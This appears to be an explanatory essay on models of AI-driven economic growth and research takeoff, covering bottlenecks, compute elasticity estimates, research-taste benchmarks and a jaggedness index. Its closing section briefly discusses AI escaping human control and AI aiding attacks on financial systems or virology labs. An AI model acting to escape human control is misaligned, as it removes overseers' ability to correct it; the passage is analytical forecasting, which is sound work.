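In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea of bottlenecks to AI. In their model, an economy needs many tasks, with an elasticity of substitution below 1 between them, and AI gradually takes over more of them. The automated tasks become cheap, so the remaining ones take up a growing share of spending and hold back growth. This is a version of Baumol's cost disease, which William Baumol illustrated by pointing out that a string quartet needs as many musicians as it ever did. According to *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), the 2017 model still allows explosive growth if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

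Jones and Tonetti call the scarce tasks weak links. They calculate what happens to total output if some tasks become infinitely productive:

growth factor = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is the share of spending that goes to those tasks and σ is the elasticity of substitution. In the harmonic-mean example, σ is 0.5 and coding's share is about 1% in the lopsided system, so infinite coding skill raises output by 1%, from 1.98 to 2.

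Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. Infinite productivity in all software tasks would therefore raise GDP by about 2% if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, and by less than 1% at Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of 0.3. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise GDP by less than 20% if σ is 0.3 but would more than triple it if σ is 0.75.

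They also simulate growth over time. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people always have to do some essential tasks. In the slower simulation, the results look the same for 75 years whether AI eventually automates everything or permanently leaves 3% of tasks to people, so nobody could tell from economic data in those decades which outcome to expect.

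Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary. They used ChatGPT to estimate when each task became automated, and the results are sensitive to its estimates. By their main estimate, machines in the private business sector have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do. That lower bound falls to 0.1 points if the true rate of automation is half of ChatGPT's estimate.

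*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts that these bottlenecks are real but argues that AI will automate the remaining tasks sooner than economists expect, and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. An AI laboratory also needs far fewer kinds of work than an economy does. It doesn't have to run kindergartens or rewire old buildings, so it could automate its last weak link many years before the rest of the economy does.

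### Weak links in an AI laboratory

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* adapts the weak-link model to AI research. It starts from the doubt that mediocre researchers, however many, could replace one genius.

The model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work that AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people become the bottleneck. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more tasks and the automated workforce doesn't grow. Each has its own returns to research:

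efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research input

capability returns = rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) · growth of research input)

Progress keeps accelerating only if both quantities are above 1. The first resembles the r of other takeoff models. The second exceeds 1 more easily when σ is high, because AI can then make up for more of the work that only people can do.

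Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so the study estimates capability from METR's time horizon and the distribution of task lengths. In its central estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The estimated returns are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, with wide uncertainty. When the inputs are varied, efficiency passes the test in 56% of simulations and capability in 85%, but both pass together in only 49%. A forecaster who looked only at the growing range of tasks that AI can do would be much too confident of an explosion.

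This is a clear improvement on a single r, but the model does not let skills vary freely. Capability and efficiency both depend on one level of technology. An AI system in the model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer, so it can't be excellent at long programming tasks but poor at short tasks that need judgement.

### Compute as the scarce input

Research also requires compute for experiments, which AI skills may not be able to replace. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If firms responded by using much more compute per researcher, the two are good substitutes. This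 method gave an elasticity of 2.58.

But the largest models grew too. If researchers need to test ideas at close to full size, the relevant input is the number of large experiments. The price of a large experiment rose faster than wages, even as compute became cheaper. With experiments as the input, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

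The two estimates have opposite implications for takeoff. If the elasticity is above 1, software progress on a fixed stock of chips accelerates when r is above 1, as in the simpler models. If the elasticity is below 1, progress accelerates only when β in the growth law is negative, meaning that ideas become easier to find as software improves. A fixed team of human researchers could then set off an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

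Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had little data on research compute, so they assumed that it equalled a third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. A different calculation of compute prices lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the dividing line.

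Laboratories might also get around a shortage of compute by extrapolating from small experiments or by choosing more informative experiments. Whitfill and Wu's second model includes a fixed benefit from extrapolation. If AI systems keep getting better at extrapolating, each chip can support more and more research. For similar reasons, *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* describes research taste as a multiplier on compute. It quotes the scenario *AI 2027*, which argued that without better choices of experiments, limited hardware would soon bring sharply diminishing returns.

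### Whether research skills rise together

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured one part of research taste separately from coding. They gave AI models and 24 human experts eight research problems, such as selecting training data. Each participant designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI agent wrote and ran all the code. The budget was 40 hours on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip. They compared participants using a compute multiplier. A model with a multiplier of 2 matches the best human expert's score with half the compute.

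The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that. But in the same runs, the quality of the final results doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration. Whether experimental taste is improving faster therefore depends on the measure. The compute multiplier seems better suited to a takeoff model, because a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips gains directly from needing less compute per result.

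The relationship between taste and general capability changed at the same time. The multiplier doubled with every 15.7 ECI points before December 2025 and has doubled with every 4.6 since. A gain of 14 points, about a year's progress on the long-run trend, would bring less than one doubling at the earlier rate and three at the later one. A forecast fitted to the earlier models would have missed most of the improvement.

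Jaffe and Sherburn put the new rate into the AI Futures Model, using Kokotajlo's inputs from August. This raised from 51% to 88% the probability that better taste alone would make each doubling of research speed arrive faster than the last, and it moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They describe these results as naive extrapolations, not forecasts, partly because they assume that the kinds of taste they didn't measure improve just as fast.

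They also applied the result to Cunningham and colleagues' model, in which progress becomes self-sustaining if each additional ECI point raises research productivity by about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimated a 9% increase per point from reports of how much AI helps engineers. Adding the gains in experimental taste takes the model past the threshold for most plausible inputs, but only if AI directs all the experiments and the laboratory spends nothing on human researchers. If a third of the budget still goes to people, the threshold is much harder to reach.

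The tasks were easier to score than much real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the data for checking progress on four of them, the multipliers of two models fell by half or slightly more. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. They also classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found none with a component new to the literature. The human experts didn't produce one either.

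AI models do worse at deciding which projects are worth starting. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. The test used 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had expressed strong preferences after discussion. Claude Fable 5 agreed with these preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Claude Opus 5 was close to chance, though it was among the best models on general tests of AI agents. On the four TasteVal tasks with and without scoring, its normal compute multiplier was 1.12, about level with the best human expert. It could evidently run a series of experiments well but could not reliably tell which proposals researchers would prefer.

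Each model's score on the 92 pairs is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. The answer key is based on researchers' opinions rather than project outcomes, and the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion. Still, *IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness using a different method. Experts compared AI-written research proposals with papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human work in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success.

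One of *TASTE*'s creators, discussing it on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes taste in easy-to-verify research from taste in hard-to-verify research. They think it is unclear whether training on one hard-to-verify benchmark would improve performance on others. The distinction could explain why models have a large general factor on ordinary benchmarks, which mostly have checkable answers, but did poorly at judging proposals and at designing evaluations for METR.

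### Measuring jaggedness

AI researchers call an uneven mix of strengths and weaknesses "jagged". Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure it. They express a model's score on each task as the number of standard deviations above or below the human average:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

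Their jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these z-scores across tasks. A model with the same z-score relative to people on every task has an index of 0. They illustrate the method with a mathematics contest and a set of visual puzzles.

| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average | Jaggedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

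The newer model improved most where it had been weak, so it is less jagged on these two tasks. Two tasks are too few to establish a trend for AI. Morris and colleagues also cap z-scores, at 3 in their example, to stop extreme values from dominating the index. A model that is 3 standard deviations above people at one task and 10 at another therefore counts as perfectly smooth. As AI passes human performance on more tests, the index will tend to fall even if the gaps between skills are widening.

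For a takeoff model, it matters which skill is weak. Poor performance on visual puzzles might not slow AI research at all, while an equal weakness in choosing experiments could slow the whole laboratory. Morris and colleagues note that the benefit of a jagged system depends on whether its strengths match the bottlenecks. They cite earlier work suggesting that engineering is the bottleneck in much of machine-learning research. If so, an excellent programmer with few ideas could speed up research considerably, as long as people supply the ideas.

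### Which forecasts change

Uneven skills can delay a takeoff and then make it more abrupt. In the harmonic-mean example, if the system with a coding skill of 100 and a judgement of 1 improves its judgement tenfold, its output rises from 1.98 to 18.2, more than ninefold. The same improvement in the balanced system, with 10 in each skill, raises output from 10 to 18.2, which is less than double. A laboratory could spend years building up coding ability that adds little to output, then benefit from all of it when judgement catches up, and past growth in output would give little warning of the jump.

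The opposite pattern is also possible. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of AI development until another part becomes the bottleneck. Suppose that training a model requires two processes, each using half the compute. If AI keeps reducing the compute needed for the first, overall efficiency may accelerate for a while, but it cannot more than double unless the second process improves too. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as in making finished models run faster, and less with designing new architectures. An acceleration that looks self-sustaining in today's data could therefore stop when the parts AI helps less with become the bottleneck.

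A takeoff in AI research may also stay confined to AI research. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, algorithmic efficiency can accelerate while the broader abilities that matter to the economy do not. AI research and the economy could then take off years apart, but a model with one capability number would give both the same date.

Some dangers could arrive before either date. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because an attacker has to break only one link in a chain. A system that is superhuman at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory, even if it is mediocre at everything else. Loss of control may depend more on a system's weakest skills. Morris and colleagues suggest that a very jagged system is less likely to escape human control, since it would still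 need people for the parts of a complex plan that it can't do. A system might therefore reach a safety threshold based on average capability after it has become dangerous at hacking, but before it poses a serious risk of escaping human control.

Other forecasts don't depend on how skills combine. If one system is at least as good as another at every skill, it can do at least as much research under all of these models. A forecaster who measures a laboratory's research speed-up and extends it a few months ahead doesn't need a list of skills, because the measurement already reflects today's bottlenecks. Over a longer forecast, a different skill is more likely to become the bottleneck.
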